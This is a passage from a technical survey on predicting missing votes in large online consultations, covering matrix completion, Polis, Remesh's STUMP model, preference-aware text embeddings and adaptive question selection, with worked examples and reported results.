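The bound depends on the size of the group only through a logarithm. To keep the second factor from exceeding √2, each person must cast at least 4 log N votes, which is 28 for a thousand people and 55 for a million. This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that data efficiency grows almost in proportion to n. But the first factor falls slowly, so halving the bound takes four times as many votes. With ten votes per person and a five-factor model, the first factor equals 1, and the bound also includes a constant whose value is unknown, so the theorem guarantees very little for the town meeting.

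The result depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. If everyone voted strictly according to which way they leaned, a resident mildly in favour of bus lanes and a passionate supporter would always give the same answer, and it would be impossible to tell them apart from their votes. When answers vary, the mild supporter sometimes says no to similar proposals, which reveals the strength of the leaning. Davenport and colleagues also show that when the noise is about as large as the leanings, a yes/no answer is almost as informative as a noisy numerical score. On movie ratings, their method did better with ratings reduced to "positive" or "negative" than a standard method did with the full scale from 1 to 5. A consultation may therefore lose little by asking people only whether they agree.

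### How Polis fills the gaps

Polis uses a much simpler rule, because its aim is to draw a map of opinion groups and not to predict votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the steps:

1. Code "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and drop anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. Fill each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people differ most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map.
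4. Move people who cast few votes further from the centre.
5. Group people who are close together on the map into between two and five clusters.

In the example above (ignoring the seven-vote minimum), the software would give Finn −0.2 for the bus lanes and +0.6 for the wider road, the averages of other people's votes on those proposals. Principal component analysis then subtracts each statement's average, which turns both filled-in values into zeros. Without a correction, this makes someone who leaves early look like a moderate. On an axis that gives the four proposals equal weight, Ana ends up at 2.4 and Finn at 1.0, although the votes Finn did cast match hers.

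Step 4 corrects for this by multiplying a person's position by √(total statements / statements they voted on). For Finn that is √(4/2), which moves him out to 1.4. Small and colleagues concede that the correction can overshoot, because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first, so a person's first few votes cover a disproportionate share of the disagreement. They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as votes, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

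The number of groups is also less certain than it looks. The software tries each number from two to five and picks the one that separates people best, but it switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row. Each calculation also starts from the result of the previous one. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups for 112 conversations from their final votes alone. His number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. But readers of a consultation report often take "the public split into two groups" as a finding, and in more than a third of these conversations the number of groups depended on the software's earlier calculations as well as the final votes.

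*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that filling in votes attributes to participants attitudes they never explicitly endorsed. This applies to every method here, and more accurate predictions don't fully answer it. It seems weaker when the predictions only help choose which statements people vote on next, and stronger when an agent counts them as votes.

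### An early system for live dialogue

Bilich and colleagues built a dialogue system for UN mediators that uses nuclear-norm completion. The model has to produce both its predictions and a measure of their uncertainty in seconds.

It learns from agree-or-disagree votes and from choices between two responses. Let A be the set of observed agreements, D the disagreements and C the pair choices in which person i preferred response j to response k. The probability of the observed answers is

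$$\prod_{(i,j)\in A}\sigma(m_{ij}+b_i)\prod_{(i,j)\in D}\bigl(1-\sigma(m_{ij}+b_i)\bigr)\prod_{(i,j,k)\in C}\sigma(m_{ij}-m_{ik}).$$

The term $b_i$ allows for people who agree with nearly everything. It does not affect choices between two responses, which depend only on the difference in leanings. If a participant has a leaning of 1.5 towards one response and 0.5 towards another, and $b_i$ is zero, the predicted probability is 82% that they agree with the first, 62% that they agree with the second, and 73% that they prefer the first.

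The model starts by assigning equal probability to every table of leanings with a nuclear norm below a limit τ, and zero probability to all others. The answers then make some of the remaining tables more probable. For each table, the predicted approval rate of a response is the average of σ(m) over all participants. The model's uncertainty about that rate is its *posterior standard deviation*, which measures how much the rate varies across the probable tables.

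The team tested the model in the crowdworker trial described earlier, on questions that ranged from hobbies to how Amazon could improve its marketplace. (The paper's text mentions five questions, but its appendix lists four, and the reported averages match those four.) Accuracy levelled off at around 15 answers per participant, where the standard deviation of the approval rates was 1.5 points. At every amount of data tested, this uncertainty was smaller than that of a baseline that amounts to ordinary vote counting, because it assumes all participants lean equally towards a response.

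A 2019 poster by Bilich and colleagues on the same work puts the levelling-off at 15 data points "per response", whereas the paper says "per participant". The paper's wording fits its other results, which are also per participant. The poster adds that the model predicts the remaining 85 or so votes on each response with 70–80% accuracy. That accuracy can't have been measured directly, because the average response received only about eleven agree-or-disagree votes.

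With the total number of tasks fixed, an equal mix of agree-or-disagree votes and pair choices predicted held-out votes about as well as any other mix. This surprised the team, since one might expect votes to be the best guide to other votes. The mix had only a small effect, so fine-tuning it probably isn't worth much effort.

The team calculated the uncertainty in two ways. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws many tables of leanings in proportion to their probability, which is thorough but slow. *Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) starts from the best-fitting table, keeps taking large optimisation steps, and treats the tables it passes through as similar draws. The last column of the table shows how far apart the two estimates were on average.

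| Answers per participant | SWA | HMC | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–5 | 9 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.96 points |
| 7.5–10 | 11 seconds | 14 minutes | 0.60 points |
| 12.5–15 | 11 seconds | 20 minutes | 0.32 points |
| 15–17.5 | 11 seconds | 23 minutes | 0.19 points |

With 15 answers per participant, SWA was more than a hundred times faster, and its best-fitting table also predicted held-out votes better. Only SWA is fast enough to use in a live dialogue. The team estimated that a complete round of answering, voting and calculation would take about two minutes with SWA.

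The close match between the two methods shows that the shortcut calculates correctly, but both methods depend on the same formula and limit τ. Lowering τ forces the leanings closer to zero, which makes the model more certain even without new votes. When τ is close to zero, every predicted approval rate is 50% with almost no uncertainty, whatever people think.

### Where the predictions fail

Lequeu and colleagues found that no method was best on every measure. Predictions from all the methods above fail for some of the same reasons.

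People often skip a vote for reasons related to how they would have voted. Suppose 60% of residents support a proposal and 40% oppose it, but 20% of supporters vote on it and only 10% of opponents do. Then 12% of residents vote in favour and 4% vote against, so the observed approval rate is 75%. A model trained on these votes will overestimate support. Testing the model on held-out votes won't reveal the error, because those votes have the same bias.

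*Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (2020) addresses this problem in the French National Assembly, where 85% of all possible votes were missing. Its model sorts members and texts into classes and estimates how likely each member is to vote, and how much that changes when the member supports the text. This improves on assuming that votes are missing at random, but the correction depends on an assumed link between support and turnout that nobody can check against votes that were never cast.

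The weighting that Polis uses to choose statements also leaves votes missing. If the first few participants pass on a statement, later ones may rarely see it. An analyst can in principle correct for these gaps because the weighting depends on votes already recorded, but can't do so when people leave for reasons of their own. Choosing questions deliberately can also make each answer more useful, but it violates the guarantees' assumption that the observed cells are random.

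Views held by few people are hard to recover even from a perfectly random sample. Candès and Plan point out that if a row has no relationship to the others, one has to see practically all of it. Their simulations also suggest a rough test for small groups. They set the penalty on the nuclear norm just high enough to remove the patterns that pure noise would create. Take a square table with a share p of its cells observed and noise about as large as the leanings. A view that a people share across b statements then stands out from the noise only if

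$$a \times b > \frac{2N}{p}.$$

In the town meeting, p is 1% and the right-hand side is 200,000. A group with its own outlook on all 1,000 proposals would need about 200 members to be detected. A hundred residents with a distinct view on a hundred proposals fill only 10,000 cells, a twentieth of what the test requires, and the model would treat their disagreement as noise. With ten times as many votes, the group would still reach only half the threshold. The calculation is crude, and a method that used information about who belonged to the group could do better. But an agent should be careful about concluding from inferred votes that a minority has no views of its own.

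Finally, these methods cannot learn anything about a person or a statement with no votes, a problem known as *cold start*. If Finn had left before voting, every score for him would have fitted equally well, and the model could only have given him an average resident's answers. A few votes may not be enough either. The model would need at least five numerical answers to work out a person's position on five factors, even if it knew all the statements' factors exactly, and it would need more if the answers were only yes or no. A proposal that a resident submits in the last minute of the meeting also has no votes to learn from, but its wording may resemble that of proposals with votes, and a language model can represent that resemblance in numbers.

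## Adding a language model to the vote data

STUMP, the prediction model of Konya and colleagues, adds the wording of proposals to a latent factor model, so a vote on one proposal also helps predict votes on others with a similar meaning.

To compare wording, it uses *embeddings*. A language model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is *cosine similarity*. For embeddings scaled to length 1 as vectors, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, written $e_j \cdot e_k$. It is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for perpendicular ones.

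### From a sentence to a predicted vote

An ordinary factor model learns a statement's factors from the votes on that statement. STUMP calculates them from the text. Lequeu and colleagues, who rebuilt the model for their own tests, give the predicted probability that person i agrees with statement j as

$$\hat{v}_{ij} = \sigma(u_i \cdot W^{T} e_j).$$

The calculation has three steps:

1. The language model turns statement j into an embedding $e_j$ of L numbers.
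2. A *projection*, which is a table of weights W with L rows and r columns, converts the embedding into r factors, $t_j = W^T e_j$.
3. As in an ordinary factor model, these and the person's factors $u_i$ give a leaning, which σ turns into a probability.

Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings have three entries and the model has one factor. The bike lanes have the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the car park has (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), and training on the votes produced weights of 2, −2 and 0. The bike lanes then have a factor of 1.6 and the car park −1.6. Someone proposes secure cycle parking at the station, and the language model gives the proposal the embedding (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). Its factor is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1. If Finn's factor is 1.5, his leaning is 1.5 and his chance of agreeing is 82%. Carla, with a factor of −1.5, has an 18% chance. Neither prediction requires any votes on the new proposal.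 The third entry has no effect because its weight is 0, perhaps because it reflects something that doesn't matter to the voters, such as sentence length.

The parts of the model learn from different data:

| Part | What it represents | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $e_j$ | The meaning of statement j | Large amounts of ordinary text, with no votes |
| Projection W | Which features of a text matter for votes | All votes by all participants |
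| Person's factors $u_i$ | Person i's outlook | Mainly person i's own votes |
| Context projection | How the question affects an answer | Votes on answers to different questions |

The context projection is useful because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "More police" means one thing in reply to "What would make you feel safer?" and another in reply to "What worries you about the new budget?". Lequeu and colleagues left the projection out because only the Remesh datasets record the question.

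One training step shows how a vote spreads. Suppose person i votes on statement j, with y = 1 for "agree" and y = 0 for "disagree", and the model had predicted agreement with probability p. A standard step of size η adds $\eta(y-p)\,e_j u_i^T$ to W. This changes any other person l's leaning towards any other statement k by

$$\eta\,(y-p)\,(e_j \cdot e_k)\,(u_i \cdot u_l).$$

The change is large when the two texts are similar and the two people have similar outlooks. If Finn votes for the bike lanes, the model raises Ana's predicted support for the cycle parking and lowers Carla's. In an ordinary factor model, the same vote would directly change only the factors for Finn and for the bike lanes.

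Using the text also reduces the number of unknowns. An ordinary model learns r numbers for every statement, whereas STUMP learns the rL weights in the projection, however many statements there are. Subtracting the same r² redundant numbers as before leaves r(N + L − r) unknowns. With five factors and embeddings of 768 numbers, a common length, the consultation on freedom of assembly has 5,350 unknowns instead of 7,990, for the same 7,547 votes. In a meeting with 100,000 residents and as many proposals, STUMP would have about five unknowns per resident, compared with about ten for an ordinary model.

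Short consultations don't get this benefit. The German tax debate had 25 propositions, so an ordinary model with five factors needs 125 numbers to describe them, while the projection W alone has 3,840 weights. With that many weights, W can give the propositions almost any factors, so their wording affects the result only if training keeps the weights small or stops early.

One could instead show a language model a person's past votes and ask whether that person would approve of a new statement. Lequeu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. The model has to run once for every missing vote. Eurhope would need about 250 million runs, so they used the model only on three smaller consultations. STUMP needs one embedding for each of eurhope's 4,366 propositions, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

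### New statements, new people and new languages

Konya and colleagues measured STUMP's performance on a set of *elicitation primitives*, basic sampling patterns from which an organiser can build a full elicitation protocol. Their abstract doesn't list the patterns or give accuracy figures. But every protocol leaves some combination of four kinds of cell to fill, and the formula shows what STUMP can use for each:

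| | Statement with votes | Statement with no votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person with votes** | The person's factors, the text, and votes on the statement | The person's factors and the text |
| **Person with no votes** | An average person's factors, the text, and votes on the statement | An average person's factors and the text |

STUMP therefore solves the cold-start problem for statements but not for people. Lequeu and colleagues tried starting each person's factors from the embeddings of the statements that person had voted on, but this was no better than starting from random numbers.

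According to Konya and colleagues, combining a language model with latent factors allows learning to transfer across groups of participants, questions and languages. If the projection from an earlier group still applies to a new one, the model has to learn only r numbers for each new person. The consultation on freedom of assembly would then have 1,535 unknowns and nearly five votes per unknown, compared with fewer than one vote per unknown in an ordinary factor model. The model can also apply what it learned from votes on earlier questions to a new question, but the features that divided people on the earlier questions may not divide them on the new one.

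Votes alone cannot connect groups that vote on entirely different proposals, and language differences are the clearest example. Suppose half the residents write and vote in German, the other half in French, and the platform translates nothing. No proposal then has votes from both groups, so a model that used only votes could reverse the sign of every factor for the French speakers and their proposals without changing any prediction within either group. This would reverse every prediction about how French speakers would vote on German proposals, and the observed votes could not determine which version was right. A multilingual language model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so a single projection can connect the two groups.

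The accuracy of this approach depends on how well the language model represents each language. Lequeu and colleagues used LaBSE, an embedding model built for many languages, and still found disparities between the languages in eurhope. An average accuracy over all 22 languages could therefore hide poor predictions for speakers of a few of them.

Remesh adopted this approach. By 2023 its main inference model combined a language model with latent factors, as Konya and colleagues reported in their work on policies for AI assistants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives STUMP's reported accuracy on Remesh as 75–80%. The earlier Remesh model by Bilich and colleagues, which ignored wording, had a similar accuracy of 70–80%, but the figures come from different data, so they don't show how much the text adds.

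### Similar wording, opposite opinions

An embedding model is likely to place "Raise the property tax" and "Do not raise the property tax" close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words, even though hardly anyone would vote for both. The problem is worst for the nearest-neighbour method, which Lequeu and colleagues also tested. This method predicts a person's vote on a new statement by copying their vote on the most similar statement they have voted on. It could easily predict that a resident who voted to raise the tax would also vote not to raise it.

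*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) distinguishes *semantic similarity*, which depends on topic and meaning, from *preferential similarity*, which is high when a person who holds one view would also endorse the other. In one example, a participant argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A paraphrase with the same opinion has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original. The similarity is higher, at 0.87, for a version that reverses the opinion by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". According to the formula for a training step, a vote for the original would at first raise the voter's predicted support for the reversed version more than for the paraphrase. STUMP would need other votes to correct this.

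Embeddings contain some information about preferences. Blair and colleagues used eleven datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements: five Polis conversations, three Remesh dialogues, and three surveys in which people wrote an opinion and then rated statements written by an AI system. In the Polis and Remesh data, they compared each participant's own text with the statements that participant had voted on. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the most similar fifth of statements than for the least similar fifth.

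This could be because the embeddings represent opinions, or because people with the same opinion use the same words. To distinguish these explanations, Blair and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version kept the opinion and changed the wording, while the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion. An embedding model passes this "hard triplet" test if it places the original closer to the version with the same opinion, which would happen half the time by chance.

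Of the four embedding models tested this way, the best was right 48.3% of the time and the worst 6.3%. On "natural triplets", which consist of a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one they rated lower, the same models were right 58–65% of the time. The results on the hard triplets suggest that most of the apparent information about preferences came from wording. They don't measure how often real predictions go wrong, because the hard triplets are deliberately extreme and real participants rarely write near-copies of each other's statements with the opposite meaning.

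The paper explains the failure by splitting each embedding into a part that reflects opinions on the topic and a remainder that reflects wording and style. Let a be the person's own text, p the statement they prefer and n the other statement. The difference in similarity is then

$$s(a,p) - s(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T,$$

where $\Delta_S$ comes from opinion and $\Delta_T$ from the rest. Cosine similarity weights the two equally. In the example about religion, the difference is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. This could be the sum of, say, +0.20 from opinion and −0.25 from wording. Halving the weight on wording would give 0.20 − 0.125 = +0.075, which puts the statements in the right order.

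### Training embeddings to track preferences

Blair and colleagues lower the weight on wording by training on hard triplets. They collected 2,000 political and social issues, had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, and had GPT-4o produce the two rewritten versions for a sample of them. None of these texts came from the eleven test datasets. They then adjusted a small number of weights in each embedding model to reduce the loss

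$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s(a,p)-s(a,n))}\right),$$

which is small when the original is much closer to the statement with the same opinion.

A theorem in the paper shows, for a simplified model, why this should help. Let λ be the weight on wording, so that cosine similarity has λ = 1, and let the expected loss be

$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_S - \lambda\Delta_T}\right)\right].$$

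Suppose that, whatever the opinions in a triplet, the wording never favours the preferred statement on average and sometimes favours the other one. Then the loss R(λ) is lower than R(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1, because the loss is already rising at λ = 0 and its slope never decreases, so it keeps rising up to λ = 1.

By the same argument, training could go too far. If the loss increases with λ at λ = 0, a slightly negative λ lowers it further, and the model would treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. That would be right for these artificial triplets but wrong for most real texts, so Blair and colleagues stop training before the model fits the triplets as closely as it could.

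The table gives the share of triplets that each embedding model ordered correctly before and after training.

| Embedding model | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

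The natural triplets matter more for predicting votes, and the best model gained only 3.4 points on them. The hard test triplets came from real participants' texts, but GPT-4o rewrote them with the same instructions used for the training triplets, so the gains on them are probably larger than they would be on reversals written by people.

The change in accuracy also varied widely by topic. For sentence-T5-XL, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.4% on Brexit and from 60.7% to 69.8% on Seattle's minimum wage, but it fell from 69.2% to 61.9% on universal basic income and from 69.7% to 65.9% on personalised chatbots. It also fell slightly on freedom of assembly. The paper reports significant differences on ten of the eleven datasets, so at least two of these three declines appear to be significant. One possible explanation is that wording is a good guide to opinion on some topics, and a model that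 gives it less weight loses useful information.

### Learning the difference from votes

When a topic already has votes, Blair and colleagues use a simpler method that is close to STUMP. They leave the embedding model unchanged and learn a projection W from the votes. The main difference is that they place each person by projecting the person's own text, with embedding $a_i$, instead of learning the person's factors from votes. The person's predicted liking for statement j is

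$$-\lVert W^{T}a_i - W^{T}e_j\rVert^2,$$

so it falls as the distance between the two projected texts grows.

With 20 factors, this method ordered 77.6% of natural triplets correctly, nine percentage points more than the preference-trained embedding. It also ordered 81.1% of hard triplets correctly without training on any. In the example about religion, the projection raised the paraphrase's similarity to 0.99 and lowered the reversed version's to −0.74. Ordinary embeddings evidently contain the difference between "for" and "against", but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. The projection outperformed the preference-trained embedding after about 50 labelled triplets on a topic, so the preference-trained embedding seems most useful before people have started voting.

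This is encouraging for STUMP, which also learns its projection from votes. But STUMP multiplies the person's and the statement's factors instead of measuring a distance. When Blair and colleagues made the same change to their own method, accuracy stayed about the same on natural triplets, at 77.9%, but fell from 81.1% to 73.3% on hard ones. STUMP may therefore still be somewhat vulnerable to reversed statements, though the comparison is not exact because STUMP's personal factors come from votes.

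Placing people by their texts also helps with the cold-start problem that STUMP leaves open. Blair and colleagues divided the data by participant, so the model had seen no votes from the people in the test. It could still use one piece of a person's writing to estimate which statements they would prefer. In the town meeting, that would cover a resident who submits a proposal without voting, but not one who neither writes nor votes.

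The 77.6% can't be compared with the accuracies for held-out votes, because it measures how well the model predicts which of two statements a person likes more. A model could rank proposals perfectly by a resident's preferences without predicting whether the resident would approve of any of them. Some of the accuracy may also reflect general popularity, since the distance formula can give a statement a low score with nearly everyone. Blair and colleagues suggest that this captures something about a statement's quality. They also warn against treating an embedding as a perfect representation of anyone's considered judgment or basing binding decisions on it.

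### Can the number of votes per person stay fixed?

Konya and colleagues call it surprising that STUMP's two protocols need only a constant number of votes per person. In an earlier version of their abstract, they wrote that this makes it possible to learn the preferences of populations "at any scale", which they later changed to "at scale".

Text does remove one obstacle to giving each resident a fixed number of votes. If a million residents in a meeting each vote on five of a million proposals at random, about 6,700 proposals will receive no votes, but STUMP can still use the wording of those proposals.

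As the meeting grows, the projection improves because it learns from more votes. But each person's factors still depend on the same small number of votes, and each proposal still receives only five votes on average. So whether accuracy can stay constant depends on the rank of the population's opinions and on what the embeddings contain.

A fixed number of votes can be enough for a growing list of proposals only if the rank stops growing. Otherwise a person's position keeps gaining dimensions, and five votes reveal less and less of it. Blair and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at about 20 factors when they fitted a separate projection to each dataset, which suggests that the rank may be limited within a topic. But the projections learned from votes had a nine-point advantage, and the researchers conclude from this that preferences have a topic-specific part that only votes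 on that topic can recover. A thousand more proposals about transport may add no new factors, but a thousand about schools probably would, and a resident's votes on bike lanes may reveal little about their views on school admissions. So a fixed number of votes seems plausible for a longer list on one topic, but much less so for a list that keeps adding topics, as a table of everyone's wishes for the future would.

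The embeddings must also contain whatever makes people vote differently on two statements. Let a statement's true factors be

$$t_j = W^{T}e_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the part that the projection cannot recover from the text. It might reflect a local controversy that the language model has no information about, such as a proposal to reopen a particular street. Suppose a resident's leaning according to the text is 0.5, and the missing part raises it to 2 for half the statements and lowers it to −1 for the other half. Predicting "agree" every time would be right 57% of the time. With the missing part, the predictions would be right 81% of the time. More participants would improve W, but they would not close this gap, because the text of each statement would still lack the same information. Accuracy can therefore stay constant as a consultation grows without being high.

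The finding that accuracy did not improve beyond five votes per person therefore has two possible explanations. Five votes may be enough to locate a person on the few factors that matter most, or the model may be unable to use the information in additional votes.

The 2022 result comes from a workshop paper based on data from one platform, where consultations tend to be small compared with the population in the claim. Lequeu and colleagues' collection includes three Remesh dialogues, each with just over 300 participants and between 767 and 1,296 statements. A trend observed in groups of this size may well continue to a few thousand people on the same question. Eight billion people is about 26 million times as many as in one of these dialogues, and the topics, languages and ways of disagreeing would change too. Lequeu and colleagues' independent tests included much larger consultations, but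 the three they used to test different numbers of votes per person had at most 1,050 participants each.

Even eurhope allows the scaling claim to be tested only over a narrow range. A random subset of 30% of its participants and 30% of its propositions would have only about five votes per participant. If votes per participant are fixed at five, random subsets can therefore test little more than a threefold increase in N and K. Testing a wider range would require a consultation whose organisers controlled who voted on what from the start.

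## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

A resident with time for ten votes could vote on any ten of the city's 1,000 proposals, and some sets of ten reveal far more than others. *Adaptive elicitation* chooses each question based on the answers so far. After each answer, the agent updates its predictions and picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the missing answers.

### What a question is worth

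The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For an unknown Z with possible values z, it is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a yes/no matter that is 90% certain has 0.47 bits, and a settled matter has none. The *expected information gain* of a question x is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer y:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(Z) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,H(Z \mid x, y).$$

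All the probabilities take account of the answers the agent already has.

Suppose a resident belongs to one of two equally likely camps, and Z is that camp. In the first camp 90% agree with a proposal, and in the second 10% do. An "agree" raises the probability of the first camp from 50% to 90%, and a "disagree" lowers it to 10%. Either way the entropy of Z falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the question gives 0.53 bits of information. If instead 60% of the first camp and 50% of the second agree, an "agree" raises the probability of the first camp only to 55%, and the question gives 0.007 bits on average. The agent would need more than 70 questions like this to learn as much as it would from the first one.

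A question can be useless even if its answer is unpredictable. If half of each camp supports a proposal, nobody can guess the resident's vote, but learning it doesn't help identify the resident's camp, so the gain is zero.

Knowing a resident's camp is useful only because it helps the agent predict missing votes. Suppose 80% of the first camp and 20% of the second support some other proposal. After the good question, the agent can predict the resident's vote on that proposal with 74% confidence instead of 50%, a gain of 0.17 bits. A second question as good as the first would add only 0.21 bits about the camp, because the first answer already makes the camp fairly certain.

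Adapting to the answers helps when the best second question depends on the first answer. Suppose a population has two camps. The first is split evenly between supporters and opponents of a congestion charge, which everyone in the second opposes. The second is split evenly over a ring road, which everyone in the first opposes. A person's view on a third proposal reveals their camp. These views divide the population into four groups, and a fixed questionnaire needs all three questions to place everyone in the right one. An adaptive questionnaire needs only two, because it can ask about the third proposal first, then ask the first camp about the charge and the second camp about the road.

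### Adaptive tests and wiki surveys

Psychometricians developed this approach for exams. A *computerized adaptive test* estimates a person's ability θ and chooses each question to make the estimate as precise as possible. In a common model, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. This is a latent factor model with one factor. An answer provides information about θ in proportion to $a^2p(1-p)$, which is largest when the person has an even chance of being right, so the test gets harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. For opinions, b becomes the point on a scale, say from left to right, at which people start to agree.

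According to *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019), Montgomery and Cutler proposed adaptive tests for opinion surveys in 2013 and used a one-factor model of political knowledge. The 2019 paper combines adaptive questions with matrix factorisation. Its method chooses a separate order of questions for each respondent and predicts the answers to the questions it omits. In simulations on several surveys, these predictions were more accurate when the method chose the questions actively.

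These tests need a and b for every question in advance, which means many people must already have answered each one. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that such tests rely on existing scales, such as personality questionnaires, and don't suit topics like misinformation, where researchers can't know beforehand which beliefs to ask about. A proposal that a resident has just submitted presents the same problem.

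*Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes a kind of survey in which the list of options can grow. Participants choose between two ideas at a time, as many times as they like, and can add their own ideas for others to vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office ran one in 2010 and 2011 for its sustainability plan, starting with 25 ideas. In about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, 244 of which the office added to the survey. Participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

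The 269 ideas form 36,046 pairs, more than the number of responses. The software is more likely to draw pairs with few votes, because equal probabilities would have left late ideas with the fewest votes. It draws a pair that already has n votes with a probability proportional to 1/(n + 1), up to a cap, so a pair with no votes is ten times as likely to come up as one with nine.

This rule adapts to the state of the survey but not to a person's earlier answers. Salganik and Levy's statistical model doesn't use correlations between ideas, so its estimate for an idea that a person never saw is the group's average, and tailoring the pairs would gain little. They suggest choosing more informative pairs in future, but warn that people may not enjoy answering them. For example, a participant who answers 20 ordinary questions worth 0.2 bits each provides 4 bits, but one who gives up after ten difficult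 questions worth 0.3 bits each provides only 3.

### Simulating the answers

A language model can estimate what a question is worth without a scale or a fixed list of camps. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, on the questions and answers of past respondents. They put each person's answers in random order and trained the model to predict every answer from the ones before it. For a new person, the method values each candidate question as follows:

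1. The model gives a probability for each possible answer to the candidate question.
2. For each of these answers, the software adds the question and answer to the person's record, and the model predicts the target answers, the ones the agent wants to know. The software calculates their entropy.
3. It averages the entropies, weighted by the probabilities from step 1, and subtracts the result from the current entropy.

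The software asks the question with the largest gain, adds the real answer to the record and starts again. This is a *greedy* strategy because it looks only one question ahead. If each question adds less information the more questions have already been asked, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the information gain of the best set of questions. The guarantee applies to information as the model calculates it, and Wang and colleagues say that their model might not always satisfy the condition.

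They tested the method on OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on American political issues. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew 20 candidate questions, five target questions and a respondent whose answers were not in the model's training data. The table shows the share of target answers that each method predicted correctly after four questions.

| Model | How it chose the questions | Accuracy |
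|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without further training | At random | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict an answer from examples | By similarity of wording to the target questions | 50.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' model | By expected information gain | 59.9% |

The baselines differ from the new method in their training as well as their questions, so the lead of nearly ten points over the better one doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed. One clue is that accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 60.7% when the method could choose from 25 questions instead of ten. In a direct comparison using the same trained model, chosen questions did better than random ones. The relative improvement was about five times as large for target answers that fewer than 30% of people had given as for all target answers. This makes sense because a few random questions are usually enough to predict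 a common opinion, and often none are needed.

The team improved on the greedy strategy by having the model look several questions ahead, simulating whole sequences of future questions and answers. This worked better on all three of their tasks, which also included a guessing game and student assessment.

### Choosing people as well as questions

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every person answers the same number of questions. If an agent acting for a large group can reach only some members in each round, it also has to choose whom to ask. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar language model with a *graph neural network*, which makes predictions from a network of connected items. Here the network connects each person to their demographic attributes and their answers, so people who share many connections end up with similar embeddings.

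Each round has four steps:

1. The language model estimates the information gain of every candidate question for every member of the group, and the software picks the question with the largest total.
2. The software sorts people into k clusters by their embeddings, where k is the number of people it can ask, and picks the person at the centre of each.
3. Those k people answer the question, and their answers become new connections in the network.
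4. The network predicts everyone else's answer. The software adds these predictions to people's records as if they were real answers and updates the embeddings for the next round.

The team tested this on three American surveys, training on respondents from the South and testing on respondents from the West. On the Cooperative Election Study (CES), with 30 yes/no policy questions, they asked 10% of the group one question per round. The method's accuracy on the target questions was, in relative terms, 17.1% higher than the best baseline's after one round and 12.6% higher after four. Four rounds produced an average of 0.4 answers per person.

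Most of that lead seems to come from filling in missing answers. None of the baselines used the network, and when the team switched parts of the method on and off, the network's predictions raised accuracy much more than better questions did. A separate comparison, which isolates the choice of people, gives accuracy on CES after four rounds for everyone and for the people who were hardest to predict without their own answers.

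| Share of people asked per round | Choice of people | Everyone | Hardest 10% | Hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 76.0% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| 30% | Random | 78.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| 30% | By cluster | 79.0% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| 50% | Random | 79.3% | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| 50% | By cluster | 80.1% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| 100% | – | 80.6% | 86.1% | 90.9% |

Asking everyone four questions improved overall accuracy by less than five points over asking nobody, because the network already had people's party, ideology and other attributes. When half the group answered, choosing them by cluster added 0.8 points to overall accuracy. More than 80% of that gain came from the hardest tenth, where accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

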